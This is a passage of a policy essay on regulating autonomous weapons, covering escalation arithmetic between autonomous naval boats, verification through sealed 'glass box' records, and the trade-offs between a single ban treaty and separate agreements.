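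Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. A country only has to consider those humans less dangerous than fully autonomous systems, even if it doesn't trust them. The example supports this, since each navy does better when its rival requires human approval. Both navies therefore have a reason to make a deal, though this benefit doesn't give either one a reason to keep it.

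One side's restraint can still make a flash war less likely, though a rival can cancel the effect by making its own weapons more aggressive. Suppose two navies have autonomous boats that fire an average of 1.5 shots for every shot fired at them. Each round of fire and return fire then multiplies the number of shots by 2.25. If one navy programs its boats to fire only 0.4 shots in return, the number falls by 40 percent each round, and the fight dies out. But if the rival responds by raising its own rate to 3, the number grows by 20 percent each round.

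These measures need fewer members than a treaty to protect civilians does. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed between themselves to stop their ships from aiming guns at each other. A treaty with 160 members would do almost nothing in a crisis between the United States and China if neither joined. Crowded seas are harder to manage than a strait with two navies, because six navies make 15 pairs, and a clash between any two could draw in the rest.

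### Verification when autonomy is a software setting

Inspectors cannot see a software setting from the outside, and Altmann and Sauer think no country would let them examine the software that runs its weapons. Even if a country did, it could change the setting back within minutes after the inspectors left.

Nuclear warheads emit radiation that inspectors can measure, but software emits nothing comparable. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads.

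They see a closer parallel in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. In biology, as in AI, both private companies and governments do research, the ability to do it has spread around the world, and most of the technology has peaceful uses. Fujimoto and Benz propose research into whether inspectors could monitor the computing power that countries use for military AI. Such monitoring might reveal a very large system, but not the cheap computer in a drone like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia.

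Altmann and Sauer instead propose sealed records, which they call "glass boxes". Every relevant weapon would securely record all the sensor and control data passing between it and its operators. If another country suspected an illegal autonomous attack, it could ask for the record, and the weapon's owner would give an encrypted copy to an international monitoring organisation. Altmann and Sauer suggest that hard-to-alter databases, such as blockchains, might make the records more trustworthy.

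These records would be very useful for enforcing the laws of war. Investigators could check what an officer saw on the screen and how long she looked before approving an attack, which would help them distinguish careful control from a token click. After the reported use of Kargu-2 drones in Libya, such records might have shown whether a person or the software selected the targets.

But a record could show only that an approval signal had reached the weapon, not that a person had sent it. A dishonest army could write a program that approved every target after a random pause of three to eight seconds. A blockchain would make the resulting entries hard to change later, but they would have been false from the start. The record might also be lost when a munition exploded or a boat sank. The army could keep a second copy at the operator's end, but that copy would have a gap whenever jamming cut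 the link.

The proposal also depends on somebody suspecting a particular attack. Random checks would help in a war with thousands of strikes. If 1 percent of an army's attacks were autonomous and inspectors examined 100 randomly chosen, unfalsified records, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one autonomous attack. Armies would probably resist random checks, since an expert can tell from sensor data how well a weapon works.

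Sealed records would do less to calm a crisis, because an international organisation might need days or weeks to examine one, while a government under attack may have only minutes to respond. If two rivals had agreed in advance to exchange records quickly, a record might support a claim that a shot had been an accident, but it would prove only that no order had passed through the box.

Rules about visible behaviour avoid much of this difficulty. A navy can tell whether a rival's boat has crossed a line or pointed its targeting radar at a ship, and it doesn't need to know whether a person or a program was responsible. So the easiest rules to verify in a crisis may be ones that don't mention autonomy.

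### Weapons A and B under four rules

A and B, the munition that hunts people in a besieged city, show how far each kind of rule reaches.

| Rule | Weapon A, the patrol boat | Weapon B, the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on targeting people | Allows it, because it targets ships | Bans it |
| Human-control rule | Allows it with limits set in advance, or with a person approving each shot | Allows it in the city only if a person approves each target |
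| Incidents agreement | Makes an unwanted battle less likely, and easier to explain | Has no effect |
| Full ban | Bans it, but allows a version that needs approval | Bans it, but allows a version that needs approval |

A ban on targeting people would not reduce the danger of an unwanted war, and an incidents agreement would not protect civilians in the city. The human-control rule and the full ban apply to both weapons, but how much they would calm a crisis depends largely on the person who approves the shots.

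A few seconds may be enough for B, because an operator who sees a child on the screen can reject the target at once. For A, the operator has to confirm that the ship ahead is an enemy warship and that no ferry is in the way. She can do both correctly in four seconds, and a lawyer who reviewed the shot would have no objection.

Those four seconds would hardly slow a flash war. If approval adds four seconds to each response in the earlier example, the tenth response comes after one minute instead of 20 seconds. To give the two governments half an hour, each response would have to take three minutes, and a navy that waited that long under fire would probably lose its boats.

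The operator can help much more by refusing to fire. If she refuses only unlawful targets, she may reject 2 percent of the shots, because nearly all her potential targets are warships. With similar operators on both sides, each shot provokes 1.47 others instead of 1.5, and the tenth response still has about 47 shots, down from 58. If the operators refuse 40 percent of the shots, each shot provokes only 0.9 others, and the fight ends after about nine more shots on average.

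To refuse that often, the operators would need orders to hold fire against some targets they could lawfully attack, such as any ship that had not yet fired at them. A human-control rule written for the laws of war would not require such orders. A rule meant for crises would have to require a person's approval and also specify when that person should refuse.

### One ban or several agreements

Altmann and Sauer want a legally binding ban on the deployment and use of autonomous weapons, which they say would address all current concerns "in one fell swoop". They consider three alternatives and find each lacking. A moratorium would be too easy to break because so much of the technology is civilian. A code of conduct based on existing law would not improve stability, and an agreement among the major powers to limit encounters would not protect civilians. None of the three would address the dignity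 objection.

They stress that a ban would prohibit a practice rather than a technology. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, for instance, protects soldiers' eyes but lets armies use lasers for other purposes. A ban on autonomous attacks could likewise permit self-driving cars and most military software.

They are right that the narrower measures leave gaps, as the comparison of A and B confirms. But a ban would also leave gaps, because it would not remove the dangers that autonomous swarms share with remote-controlled ones, such as the pressure to use them before losing them. It would probably also have to exempt defences against incoming missiles, and if both sides had defences that fire back at the source of an attack, their responses to each other could still escalate the conflict.

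The complaint that a moratorium would be easy to break applies equally to a permanent ban. Altmann and Sauer reply that a ban might offer enough advantages for governments to put real resources into verification. That is possible but speculative, and Altmann and Sauer made the argument in 2017, when they could still write that no clear division existed between countries with these weapons and countries without them. Today, armies that already depend on nearly autonomous drones have more to lose from a ban.

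Horowitz puts more weight on confidence-building measures. He observes that the United States generally opposes limits on military capabilities but has been willing to consider limits on the use of AI with nuclear weapons, so human control of launch is a promising place to start. Scharre thinks a ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people would be more achievable than a general one. Combining this ban with an incidents agreement and a nuclear-launch pledge would cover B, reduce the danger from A, and keep the worst accidents from becoming nuclear.

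This package is easier to negotiate because each part requires less of governments, but it is also weaker. Governments can drop a voluntary measure during a crisis, when they need it most, and the sailors whom A might kill would get no protection from an algorithm's decision. The existing measures have achieved little so far. Two of the three largest military powers have not endorsed the Political Declaration, and the American and Chinese governments have not published a definition of the incidents their channel will cover.

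Choosing between one treaty and several agreements also means choosing where to negotiate. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes complaints that the CCW talks focus so much on the laws of war that they neglect human rights, unintended escalation and strategic stability. Some critics want to discuss these subjects elsewhere, such as at the UN General Assembly or the international summits on responsible military AI that began in the Netherlands in 2023.

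SIPRI's essay warns that moving or widening the debate has drawbacks. If the CCW added escalation to its agenda, the experts would need more time or would have to cover each subject in less depth. Parallel talks could duplicate work or produce conflicting rules. The CCW is also one of the few places where the major powers still discuss arms control, and some of them may value its narrow agenda and consensus rule. China, for example, abstained in 2024 on a General Assembly committee's resolution about responsible military AI.

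A single treaty could in principle serve both purposes if it had rules on human control for every member and an extra chapter, for countries with rival forces, on encounters between those forces. The CCW mandate of November 2026 might leave room for such a chapter under "other possible measures". But the 128 members would then have to agree by consensus on details that matter mainly to a few navies, and those navies would have to discuss their operations in front of the other members.

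Separate agreements look more practical than a single treaty. Most countries can help protect civilians by joining a treaty on human control, even if the largest powers stay out at first. The United States and China could agree on how far apart to keep their uncrewed boats without waiting for the CCW experts to report in 2028. The risk is that a government will sign the easier agreement and use it as an excuse to avoid the other, leaving either the danger to civilians in a besieged city or the risk of escalation in the strait unaddressed.
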